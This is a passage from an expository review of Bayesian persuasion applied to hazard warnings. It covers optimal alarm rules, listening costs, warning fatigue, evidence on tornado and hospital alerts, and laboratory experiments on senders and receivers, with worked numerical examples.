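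They also find the best public rule when thresholds cluster around a typical value, as in a bell curve. The warner publishes the exact forecast whenever it is below some cutoff and issues the same alarm for everything above it. Suppose forecasts are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and thresholds are most common at 0.5 and thin out evenly to nothing at 0 and 1. The best cutoff is then about 0.23, and on average 55% of people act, compared with 50% if the warner published every forecast or none. Publishing low forecasts loses the warner few people, because few have thresholds that low, and it raises the average forecast behind the alarm, so more people act when the alarm is issued.

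A warner who cares only about action should publish everything if higher thresholds are always more common than lower ones, and nothing if lower thresholds are always more common. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) gives conditions for both extremes in a more general setting. When thresholds are clustered, the warner publishes more if it cares more about people's welfare or if everyone becomes more reluctant to act.

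### When people have their own evidence

People may also have evidence about the hazard itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this smooths the warner's payoff graph, because the warner can no longer predict exactly who will act at each belief. The best alarm then does not have to leave anyone exactly indifferent between acting and not acting.

In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, Guo and Shmaya (2019) derive the warner's best rule. Their example involves an online shop and a customer, but it uses the same numbers as the forecast example, in which the audience needs a probability of 0.75 to act and the warner's best cutoff is 0.5. Suppose each resident can also look at the sky, and the chance that it looks threatening equals the forecast. The best rule now has two alarms. Everyone obeys a firm alarm, which covers forecasts between about 0.66 and 0.88. Only people who have seen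 a threatening sky obey a vaguer alarm, which covers forecasts from about 0.45 to 0.66 and those above 0.88. When the forecast is very high, most people have seen a threatening sky and will act on the vague alarm, so the warner can group these forecasts with the weakest ones to make that alarm credible. On average people act 45% of the time, down from 50%, and those who saw a threatening sky now gain from the firm alarm.

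The warner may not know what other information people have. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, design a method for a sender who observes only whether people act. The sender tries messages of varying strength and looks for the strengths at which the share of people who act jumps. Each jump corresponds to one thing that people might have learned elsewhere, and its size gives the probability that they learned it. The sender then uses the best rule for the audience it has inferred.

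The sender learns slowly. Vurankaya and Topcu guarantee that the sender's total shortfall, compared with a sender who knew everything from the start, grows no faster than roughly the three-quarters power of the number of rounds. Halving the limit on the average shortfall per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. The outside source must also stay the same throughout, and the sender must already know the prior and the audience's costs. A volcano observatory will never see enough eruptions to learn this way, though an online shop may have enough customers.

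### When people start from different beliefs

So far everyone has shared the warner's prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender and a receiver who openly disagree about how likely something is but agree on how each test works. The paper shows that the receiver's posterior can be calculated from the sender's, whatever the test. For a hazard that either happens or doesn't, the audience's odds after any message equal the warner's multiplied by a constant, the ratio of the audience's prior odds to the warner's.

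Suppose the warner's prior is 0.10, but the town, which has an action threshold of 0.25, has a prior of 0.05. The constant, which is the ratio of the town's prior odds to the warner's, is (1/19)/(1/9), or about 0.47. An alarm that raises the town's belief just to 0.25 raises the warner's to 0.41. To keep its alarms persuasive, the warner can sound false alarms in at most 16% of safe periods. It therefore expects the town to shelter in 24% of periods, instead of the 40% it would expect if the town shared its prior.

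The disagreement also loosens the averaging constraint, because each side expects only its own average belief to stay fixed. The town expects its belief to average 0.05 whatever the warner does. But the warner thinks hazards are twice as common, so it expects full disclosure to raise the town's average belief to 0.10. When the two sides agreed, the warner had no reason to prefer one rule over another if the town bought sandbags in proportion to its belief. If such a town is more sceptical than the warner, the warner expects to sell more sandbags by revealing everything.

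Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement can help a sender even when the audience is already more enthusiastic than the sender. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician assigns these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat assigns them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit they expect, which is 1.7. The politician thinks a full test would probably disappoint the bureaucrat, so orders one that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5, and if not, it rises to 1.83. The politician thinks a rise is 90% likely, and so expects effort to average 1.8. In the same way, a warner who privately thought a danger was probably minor could choose a test that they expected to make a worried public more worried. This isn't possible when there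 are only two possible outcomes, as in the town's case.

The warner may not know the audience's prior. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) returns to the prosecutor and the judge, but this prosecutor is new and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all wanted convictions, only half of the people convicted were guilty, and the prior is 20%. If they all wanted acquittals, everyone convicted was guilty, along with half of those acquitted, and the prior is 70%. Rosenthal shows that the safest course is to assume the lowest prior and recommend convicting every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This guarantees the usual 40% conviction rate, and a higher rate if guilt is more common.

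By the same reasoning, a new warner in a town that shelters 40% of the time should assume a prior of 0.10 and sound false alarms in a third of safe periods, which is the rule that a predecessor who wanted only to make people shelter would have used. This method requires a single worst case, so it fails if the audience has two actions and there are more than two possible states, such as hazards of several severities. In that case, better data on how common each state is will always help the warner.

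### Publishing the probability

A warner can publish its probability estimate and let people decide for themselves, so it doesn't need to choose whose threshold to aim at or know anyone's costs. Kolotilin and colleagues show that full disclosure gives everyone, whatever their threshold, at least as high an expected benefit as any other rule. With perfect instruments and a prior of 0.10, full disclosure would cut the ready group's expected cost from 10 to 2 and the reluctant group's from 10 to 5.

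The warner in the two-group example would dislike this, because it would cut the share of the public that acts from 25% to 10%. The loss is much smaller when thresholds vary more. Publishing every forecast lowers the share from 55% to 50% in the clustered example, and would not lower it at all if thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A warner that resists publishing therefore gains most from secrecy when many people have nearly the same threshold. A warner with balanced aims may have no reason to resist. In *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*, a government that gives similar weight to the economy and public health does best to be fully transparent.

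Two objections to publishing the probability are stronger. People who ignore the harm they do to their neighbours will act too rarely on an accurate number, as in the earlier example of the damaged houses. People with a different prior will also read the number differently. If the warner's prior was 0.10 and a household's was 0.05, the household should treat a published 0.30 as about 0.17, and may stay at home when the warner thinks it should leave. To persuade the household, the warner would also have to publish its evidence.

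Many people have never worked out their own action threshold. An agency can help them by publishing the probability of the hazard along with a recommendation for each of several kinds of household. A rational audience that knows the probability learns nothing more about the hazard from a recommendation, so the agency can't use the recommendation to get that audience to act on extra false alarms.

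## Audiences that pay to listen

A forecast helps only the people who follow it, and following it takes effort. They have to keep a radio on, read the bulletin and work out whether it applies to their street. Rational inattention is the theory that people weigh this effort against what the information is likely to save them, and ignore information that isn't worth it. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, start from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 argument that most of the cost of information in an information-rich world falls on the recipient.

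### The price of listening

Suppose the town must pay 2 per period to hear the warnings, whether or not an alarm sounds. If the warner uses its preferred rule, sounding an alarm in 40% of periods, the town is no better off than it would be with no warnings, so it won't pay to hear them. The warner's influence then falls from 40% of periods to none.

To win the town back, the warner has to leave it a gain of at least 2. An alarm precedes every hazard, so obeying the alarms saves the town an average loss of 10 per period, and each alarm costs it 25. If alarms sound in a share a of periods, the town listens as long as

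10 − 25a ≥ 2,

so a can be no more than 0.32. Over 1,000 periods, the warner sounds 320 alarms instead of 400. It still sounds one before each of the 100 hazards, so the share of alarms that come true rises from 25% to 31%. The town now spends an average of 8 per period on protection and 2 on listening, which again adds up to 10. The alarms are more accurate, but the effort of following them uses up the whole gain.

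Even a perfect and honest warner saves this town only 7.5 per period, so nobody would follow warnings if listening cost more than that. The limit is much lower for rare hazards. With a prior of 0.01 and the same costs, perfect warnings would be worth 0.75 per period, so a town that had to pay 2 to follow them would do better to ignore them.

A siren or phone alert removes most of this burden, because people don't have to do anything until it sounds. If people bear the cost of 2 only when an alert arrives, because they have to stop and find out what to do, it adds to the cost of protection. The action threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.27 (27/100), and the warner can sound the alarm in 37% of periods. For the rare hazard, the warner could sound the alarm in 3.7% of periods and the town would still respond.

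A listening cost also makes the warner's commitment more important. The town can't recover the 2 it pays to listen, so once it has paid, it will obey any alarm with at least a 25% chance of being right. A warner that could then change its rule would go back to 400 alarms, and a town that foresaw this would never start listening.

*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) studies this problem with a salesperson who can't promise what the next part of the pitch will contain and a buyer who can walk out at any moment. Persuasion can fail completely. If the buyer expects to learn little and is about to leave, the salesperson tries for a quick sale with as little information as possible, which isn't worth staying for. But if listening takes little enough effort, the same two people could also reach outcomes ranging from almost full disclosure to almost the rule the salesperson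 would most prefer. A buyer who expects more information will wait through a pause instead of deciding, so the salesperson has to provide that information. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other, so an audience that has given up on a warner may be hard to win back.

Having to keep messages short can also limit a warner. Mengqi Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, gives the example of a founder pitching to an investor in a lift. The investor puts the chance of success at 0.5 and needs 0.6 to invest. The most persuasive pitch would work five times in six, but is too long for the ride. The better of two short pitches works half the time, but when it fails, it leaves the investor's estimate at 0.2, too low for a second pitch to succeed. The weaker pitch works only 40% of the time, but failure leaves the estimate at 1/3, high enough that the founder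 can use the stronger pitch outside the lift and succeed 64% of the time overall. Similarly, a warner limited to short alerts may do best with a first message that doesn't rule out the hazard, so that people stay interested in the next one.

### Who listens

Listening is more of a burden for some households in a town than for others. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) separates the effect of a sender's rule on how many people pay attention from its effect on what those people do. Suppose each household's listening cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 per period. The table shows the results of four alarm rules, all of which include an alarm before every hazard.

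| Share of periods with an alarm | Share of alarms that are false | Gain from obeying, before listening cost | Share of households that listen | Share of public sheltering, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 32% | 69% | 2 | 20% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 7.5 | 75% | 7.5% |

The warner does best by sounding the alarm in 20% of periods. Half of the alarms are then correct, and most households that listen gain from it, because the warner must also attract households with higher listening costs. Even so, half of the town hears no alarm before a real hazard, compared with a quarter if the warner were fully honest.

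In Dall'Ara's model, senders reveal more when attention has a small cost than when it is free. People gain most from listening when their action threshold is close to their prior. With a prior of 0.10, a possible loss of 100 and perfect warnings, a household with a threshold of 0.10 would save 9 per period by listening. A household with a threshold of 0.9 would save only 1, because it would gain little from acting even if the hazard were certain. One with a threshold of 0.01 would save 0.9, because it would protect itself even without a warning. If listening costs 2, the last two households will ignore even a perfect warner, so a lack of interest doesn't prove that false alarms have driven people away.

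### When saying less helps

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a warner who cares about the quality of people's decisions but not about the effort they put into them. It shows that full information is always best only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the warner can do better by withholding information on some of them so that people attend to the others.

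An agency can sometimes reduce a household's flood losses by leaving useful information out of a bulletin. Suppose a rainfall forecast saves the household 3 on average and takes effort worth 1 to read, while a street map of likely flooding saves 6 and takes effort worth 4.5. Reading both saves 9 but takes effort worth 8, because people tire. The household therefore reads only the forecast, for a net gain of 2. If the agency leaves the forecast out, the household reads the map instead. The losses it avoids double from 3 to 6, which the agency prefers, but its net gain falls to 1.5. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) makes the same point with a teacher who leaves out some material so that a student will concentrate on what matters more.

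Bloedel and Segal measure attention by how much a person's impression of a message reveals about the message, so their model allows for people who half-read a bulletin and make mistakes. A warner with the audience's interests at heart should reveal everything if the only question is whether a hazard is coming, but not if the hazard has a range of possible severities. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that the best policy is to give a plain recommendation when the right action is obvious and full details when it isn't. A storm service that followed this policy would say "leave" or "stay" in the clearest cases and publish its measurements only for the storms in between. People would then look more closely at those storms and make better decisions overall.

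Warners with other motives can exploit inattention. In Bloedel and Segal's two-state case, such a sender, like the town's warner, has to provide more information than it would if attention were free. With many states, it gains by publishing details that lead hurried readers into mistakes, so a detailed bulletin is not always a sign of good faith. For example, people with a threshold of 0.75 might misread a forecast of 0.7 as high enough to act on, which they wouldn't do if the warner had told them plainly that it was too low.

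### Checking an alarm before obeying it

People can also make an effort to check an alarm. In January 2018, Hawaii officials mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile to phones across the state. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* cites research that found people looked for more information and watched what others were doing.

An alarm that leaves the town just willing to obey is very fragile if the town can check it. After such an alarm, the town expects to lose 25 whether or not it obeys. If it knew for certain whether the hazard was coming, it would pay for protection only one time in four, at an average cost of 6.25. It would therefore pay up to 18.75 to check, three-quarters of the cost of protection.

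Suppose a check costs 10. If an alarm is correct with probability q, checking it costs the town 10 + 25q on average, because the town then shelters only if the alarm is correct. Obeying without checking costs 25, so the town does this only if q is at least 0.6. If the warner kept its alarms at 25% accuracy, the town would check them all and shelter in only 10% of periods. The warner does better by sounding alarms in 17% of periods, with 60% of them correct, because the town obeys these without checking. Being able to check therefore lowers the town's average cost from 10 to 4.2, even though the town never checks.

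*Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) studies an audience that sometimes checks. Its example is an online shop, but the numbers also fit a forecast audience with a threshold of 0.6. If the audience couldn't check, a warner who only wanted people to act would sound the alarm for every forecast of 0.2 or more. If the audience can pay 1 (when the possible loss is 100) to look up the exact forecast, and this works 90% of the time, the warner's best cutoff rises to 0.34 and it uses two kinds of alarm. People obey the firm alarm without checking. It covers forecasts from 0.50 to 0.92, because people gain little from checking forecasts near 0.6. The other alarm covers the lowest and highest forecasts above the cutoff, and people check it and act unless they find the forecast is below 0.6. The average forecast behind an alarm rises from 0.60 to 0.67, people act 52% of the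 time instead of 80%, and the audience gains from the warnings.

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, reach the opposite conclusion for a large public whose members have different checking costs. Their sender can withhold proof but can't fake it, and can go back on its plan to disclose. They find that the sender's public messages become less informative as these costs fall because, they argue, bold claims invite scrutiny.

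This explanation doesn't fit Lukyanov and Safaryan's own formula. A person whose belief after the message is μ gains μ(1 − μ) by checking, which is 0.25 when μ is 0.5 and 0.09 when it is 0.9. People would therefore check vague messages more than bold ones. Lukyanov and Safaryan also accept that easier checking can lead to more precise messages if the sender is fully committed. Yang's result seems the better guide for warners with a published rule, but the effect of easy fact-checking on other warners remains uncertain.

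### Three explanations of warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is the weakening of people's response to alarms after they have received many. People may have decided that the alarms aren't worth their attention, which is called rational inattention. They may have habituated, responding less to any stimulus that keeps recurring, however informative it is. Or they may have learned from the record that the source is poor. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a warner issues fewer false alarms.

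If people are rationally inattentive, they decide whether to listen based on how useful they expect future warnings to be. A town with a listening cost of 2 would ignore a warner who sounded 400 alarms in 1,000 periods, but would abruptly start listening again once it learned that the number had dropped to 320. It would have to learn this from another source, because it had stopped listening to the alarms. Making the warnings easier to follow could also get it to listen again.

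Habituation depends on the total number of alarms, so correct alarms contribute to it as much as false ones. Cutting false alarms helps because people hear fewer alarms, and the reduction doesn't need to be announced. A new siren sound should also restore some of the response, though it carries no more information than the old one.

If people learn from a warner's record, their response recovers slowly after the warner improves. Suppose a town has heard 100 alarms, of which 20 were correct, and ignores them because it responds only when at least 25% are correct. The warner then improves so that half its alarms are correct. If the town judges by the whole record, it will take 20 more alarms for the town to start responding, or about eight years at two or three alarms a year. A warner can speed this up by explaining its false alarms, because the explanation changes what people infer from them.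 According to PrepareCenter, a false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand why it happened. This fits learning better than habituation, though according to the same note, repeated false alarms have a different effect from a single one.

### Tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, provide the best-known evidence that false alarms increase tornado deaths. In their regression on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries from otherwise similar tornadoes. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

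Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. By that estimate, forecasters' shift after 2011 towards fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes would not have saved lives overall.

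In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied what people did when a warning came, which casualty figures don't show. They surveyed about 800 residents of counties that had just had a tornado warning, within a month of each event. Each additional 10 percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds that a resident took any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, which they believe was the first direct evidence of its kind.

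The residents didn't seem to know how often their warnings were false. More than half the warnings were false in most of the areas, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' ratings. If people were judging the record, those in the counties with the highest ratios would probably have noticed. Habituation could work without such awareness, but so could some other difference between the counties that the survey didn't measure.

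Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states, conducted in 2016. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. Respondents put the ratio at 39% on average, while the actual figure for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates were uncorrelated with the actual ratios. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Only 11% gave disbelief in the alert as a reason for not acting, while 33% said they hadn't thought the storm was a threat.

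These surveys could easily have missed a modest effect. The average respondent's county had received only about 12 warnings in five years, so one more or one fewer tornado could change its false alarm ratio by eight percentage points. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The surveys also relied on people's memories of what they had done.

Respondents to Lim and colleagues' surveys mostly reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to future warnings. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Looking for more information resembles the checking in Yang's model, and it could be dangerous when a tornado is minutes away.

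Earlier research on hurricanes and floods, which Trainor and colleagues review, also found little sign that false alarms put people off. Rational inattention gives a reason to expect a weak effect for tornadoes. Warnings come only two or three times a year in these counties and take little effort to receive, and sheltering for half an hour is a small burden. A household can therefore put up with many false alarms and still gain from listening.

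### Alerts in hospitals

Software that checks prescriptions interrupts doctors and nurses much more often, with alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. According to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, staff override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. One large academic hospital introduced a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and staff became more willing to accept them.

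A high override rate doesn't prove that staff are tired of alerts. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, overriding 87% of all alerts may be roughly right. The important question is whether staff also dismiss significant alerts, which the overall rate doesn't measure. The redesign doesn't identify the cause either, because it cut the number of alerts and presumably also made them more accurate. If the hospital kept every significant alert, their share rose from 8% to about a third, so all three explanations predict the improvement.

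Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used patient records to try to separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. One was overload, which includes the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones and is close to a listening cost. The other was habituation, or desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. According to the prescribing review, the study found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per patient visit, which either cause could explain.

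*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared the nurses at a single point in time, so busier wards may account for some of the difference.

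Clinicians' accounts support more than one explanation of why they disregard alerts. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts were ineffective, so staff didn't rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved". That person had learned that the alerts were poor and stopped paying attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* instead describes overriding as a habit that can lead clinicians to miss important alerts. In some of the studies that *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms on patient monitors. Of the review's 48 studies of such alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed.

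Staff can also distinguish between kinds of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* analyses about 124,000 alerts of three levels at a specialist hospital. The system stopped the prescription in 97% of cases with a mandatory alert, 54% with a warning and 1% with a reminder. Some of this difference is probably due to how hard it was to proceed after each kind of alert. Reminders made up 42% of alerts but stopped only 517 of 52,146 prescriptions, so the hospital could have dropped them and lost very little.

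## How people respond to designed warnings in the laboratory

Field data rarely show why people ignore a warning, because the hazard, the location and the record of false alarms all vary together. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the hazard, the costs and the information, and can change them one at a time.

### Recommendations and probabilities

In Bolton and Katok's main study, 240 university students each played 100 rounds of the cost-loss game introduced earlier. They could pay 25 or 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100, or take the risk. The probability of the loss changed from round to round and averaged one half.

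Some students learned nothing about the round in advance, some saw the exact probability, some got only advice to pay or to take the risk, and some got both. The advice followed the cost-loss rule, and students read in the instructions that following it would earn the most money on average, so the warner and the students had the same goal.

When the cost was 75, the sensible default was to take the risk, so advice to pay was an alarm. When the cost was 25, the sensible default was to pay, so advice to take the risk was an all-clear. The table shows how often students made the better choice when it was the default and when it was not.

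| What students saw | Kept to the default (cost 75) | Kept to the default (cost 25) | Heeded an alarm (cost 75) | Heeded an all-clear (cost 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Advice | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

(With no forecast, students departed from the default at the right moment only by chance.)

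Advice worked best when it matched what students would have done anyway. When it didn't, giving them only the probability worked much better. Fear of losses can't explain this, because a student who feared losses would readily obey alarms and resist all-clears, but students were reluctant to follow either when given advice alone.

Bolton and Katok's benchmark implies that the probabilities of a loss ranged evenly from 0 to 1, as in the forecast example, so about seven in eight alarms came before a real loss. Three in four would have been enough to make paying worthwhile, but students who had only advice ignored 38% of the alarms.

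Giving people both a probability and a recommendation did almost as well as giving them the better of the two in each case, and the remaining differences weren't statistically significant. This supports publishing both, though most of the benefit for alarms came from the probability.

### Wrong forecasts and the default

Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of advice to a "cry wolf" effect. In their regression estimates, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that a student would depart from the default when a new forecast called for it. The drop was about 5% for students who saw probabilities and 9% for those who had only advice. Earlier wrong forecasts had no significant effect on how often students followed a forecast that favoured the default.

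Practice, by contrast, raised the odds by about 2.5% per round. Forecasts were wrong in roughly three rounds out of ten, so the two effects nearly cancelled out for students who had only advice.

The phrase "cry wolf" is somewhat misleading here, because Bolton and Katok count every wrong forecast as a false alarm. When paying to avoid the risk cost 75, about nine in ten of the errors would have been missed hazards, in which a loss struck after the forecast favoured taking the risk. When paying cost 25, most of the errors were false alarms in the usual sense, yet they made students less willing to accept an all-clear. The simplest reading is that after errors of either kind, people return to what they would do without a warner. If so, when people do nothing by default, missed hazards as well as false alarms can make them less likely to obey an agency's warnings.

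Bolton and Katok ran a second study with 118 students at another university, all with a cost of 75. Half read an explanation of how the advice compared the cost with the average loss. The explanation weakened the cry-wolf effect a little but did not significantly increase the share of alarms that students obeyed. Showing the probability did significantly increase that share. Publishing an alarm rule may therefore be a poor substitute for publishing the forecast.

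### Senders who design the rule

Fréchette and colleagues gave the warner's role to students with motives of their own, which Bolton and Katok's warner lacked. In their experiment, 384 undergraduates played 25 rounds as either sender (the warner) or receiver, with a new partner each time. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

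A red ball corresponds to the hazard and a red guess to protective action. The prior probability of red is 1/3, and the action threshold is 1/2. The sender used sliders to set how often each colour would produce each message, and the receiver saw the settings. The sender's best rule is to report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which should lead the receiver to guess red two-thirds of the time.

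Fréchette and colleagues varied the chance that the announced rule would produce the message. If it did not, the sender could choose a message after seeing the ball. In half of the treatments the sender could lie about the colour or withhold it, and in the other half could only withhold it. The researchers measured how much the messages revealed by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages reveal nothing and 1 if they reveal everything.

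| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment led senders who could lie to reveal more and senders who could only withhold information to reveal less. The two groups were also predicted to reveal the same amount under full commitment, but they did not.

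Much of the gap came from senders who behaved as if they had no commitment, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. When senders could lie and had 80% commitment, 46% of their strategies were close to the best rule, but 30% announced "red" almost regardless of the ball, so a rational receiver would learn nothing from the announcement. When senders could only withhold information, the same blindness led them to disclose almost everything. Senders who could lie were less informative than predicted, whereas an aversion to lying would have made them more informative. We can't tell from the experiment whether the blind senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged their receivers.

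Senders did better in a simpler game. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, gave senders only four rules to choose from, 80 paid rounds and feedback on what each rule had earned on average. As Lu (2017) describes in *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”*, senders sorted virtual coloured cards into coloured envelopes, and receivers saw the colour of one envelope and guessed the card inside. The 84 participants' results were close to the theory. Senders chose the best rule more often than any other, and chose it more as they gained experience. Receivers behaved as predicted in 91% of rounds.

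In their *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022), Fréchette and colleagues raised the receiver's threshold for guessing red to 3/4 by paying less for a correct red guess. Senders revealed more in response, but the increase was only about a third of what was predicted. A significant minority kept using rules that would have persuaded only receivers with the lower threshold. Someone who warns about rare hazards gets much less practice than these senders did, and may be slow to adjust to a new audience.

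### How much evidence receivers want

The supplement also reports a version with full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue". When the evidence put the chance of red at one half or more, receivers guessed red 57% of the time, compared with 11% when it was lower. Some guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive. With enough evidence for red, receivers were also more likely to guess red if the message was "red" (62%) than if it was "blue" (38%).

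Most receivers were consistent, though. Nearly nine in ten had a personal threshold that explained more than 80% of their guesses. A quarter of receivers had thresholds within five percentage points of a rational receiver's, while others were too sceptical or too gullible.

A just-willing alarm depends on what people do when they are exactly indifferent. Receivers at a posterior of 0.5 are indifferent, so either choice is rational. In an earlier version of their paper, Fréchette and colleagues report that these receivers did what the sender wanted only about half the time, both in Nguyen's experiment and in one by Au and Li (2018). Au and Li's senders chose the posterior directly, so receivers had nothing to calculate, and arithmetic errors can't explain the result there.

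Fréchette and colleagues also calculated which rule would have earned senders the most from the receivers they actually faced. With full commitment and freedom to lie, the best rule had a correlation of 0.60, compared with the 0.50 that the theory predicts. This corresponds to reporting "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of half of them, which leaves the posterior after "red" at 0.57.

### The margin a warner has to leave

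*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses an example to show how fragile a rule without a margin for error is. A third of a seller's apples are good, and a buyer will buy an apple if the chance that it is good is at least one half. The seller recommends every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones, and sells about two-thirds of the batch. If the buyer instead thinks that 32% of the apples are good, or the seller accidentally recommends 50.1% of the bad ones, the buyer buys nothing.

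In Yang and Zhang's model, the receiver may choose any action that is nearly as good as the best one, so the sender has to plan for the one that is worst for the sender. Suppose the town might ignore any alarm unless obeying it saves at least 5 on average. The posterior after an alarm then has to be 0.30 instead of 0.25, so the warner can sound the alarm in only 33% of periods instead of 40%. The town's average cost falls from 10 to 8.3. In more complicated cases, a plain recommendation may no longer be the best message. Yang and Zhang construct an example with two actions and three possible states in which richer messages give the sender at least twice the payoff of plain recommendations.

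Real audiences probably shift gradually from ignoring alarms to obeying them. Suppose half of the town's households obey an alarm that leaves them indifferent between obeying and ignoring it, and more obey as alarms become more accurate. The obedience figures in this table are invented, but they follow the gradual pattern in the experiments.

| Share of alarms that are correct | Share of periods with an alarm | Households that obey | Share of public sheltering, on average | Average cost per household |
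|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 50% | 20.0% | 10 |
| 30% | 33% | 70% | 23.3% | 8.8 |
| 35% | 29% | 85% | 24.3% | 7.6 |
| 40% | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 6.6 |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 2.5 |

A warner who only wants people to act immediately does best when 35% of their alarms are correct. They sound fewer alarms and get more people to shelter than they would by following the theory.

People may also misjudge what an alarm means. De Clippel and Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* studies receivers who update their beliefs incorrectly. The effect on the town depends on the direction of the mistake. If the town moves only half as far from its prior as Bayes' rule requires, an alarm has to justify a posterior of 0.40 to bring the town's belief to 0.25. The warner can then sound the alarm in only 25% of periods, and the town's average cost falls to 6.25. If the town moves 25% too far, it will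 obey alarms that are correct only 22% of the time. The warner then sounds the alarm in 45% of periods, and the town's average cost is 11.4, which is higher than with no warner.

Underreacting protects people from a warner who exaggerates but hurts them when the warner is honest. An alarm that should raise the probability to 0.35 would leave the slow town's estimate at 0.225, so its residents would stay at home when they ought to shelter.

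### Stakes, vague rules and hidden motives

The stakes in these games were small. Bolton and Katok paid $1 for every 1,000 tokens, so a student who ignored every forecast and always kept to the default would have earned only about 31 cents less over the whole session than one who used the forecasts perfectly. Some students may reasonably have decided that the forecasts weren't worth much thought. People might think harder about a real hurricane warning, but they would also have to consider things the game leaves out, such as leaving a house unguarded or a relative behind.

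The hazards were also common in these experiments. Losses occurred half the time in Bolton and Katok's game, and the ball was red a third of the time in Fréchette and colleagues' game, with action thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75. Neither game tested whether people will act on an alarm that is wrong nineteen times in twenty, as an orchard owner with a threshold of 0.05 should.

In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, receivers saw the sender's exact rule and knew how the sender earned money. They used this knowledge sensibly, and mostly disregarded the announced rule when the sender had only 20% commitment. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, the experimenters assured students that the advice was in their interest. Outside the laboratory, people often have at best a verbal description of the rule, and have to guess what the warner wants. They may then trust an honest warner too little and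 a self-interested one too much.

Evidence from outside the laboratory can't yet fill these gaps. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes non-experimental research on the theory as sparse, and proposes a way to test whether observed behaviour is consistent with optimal persuasion without making assumptions about the sender's preferences. The test would still be hard to apply to public warnings because it requires knowing the receiver's preferences.

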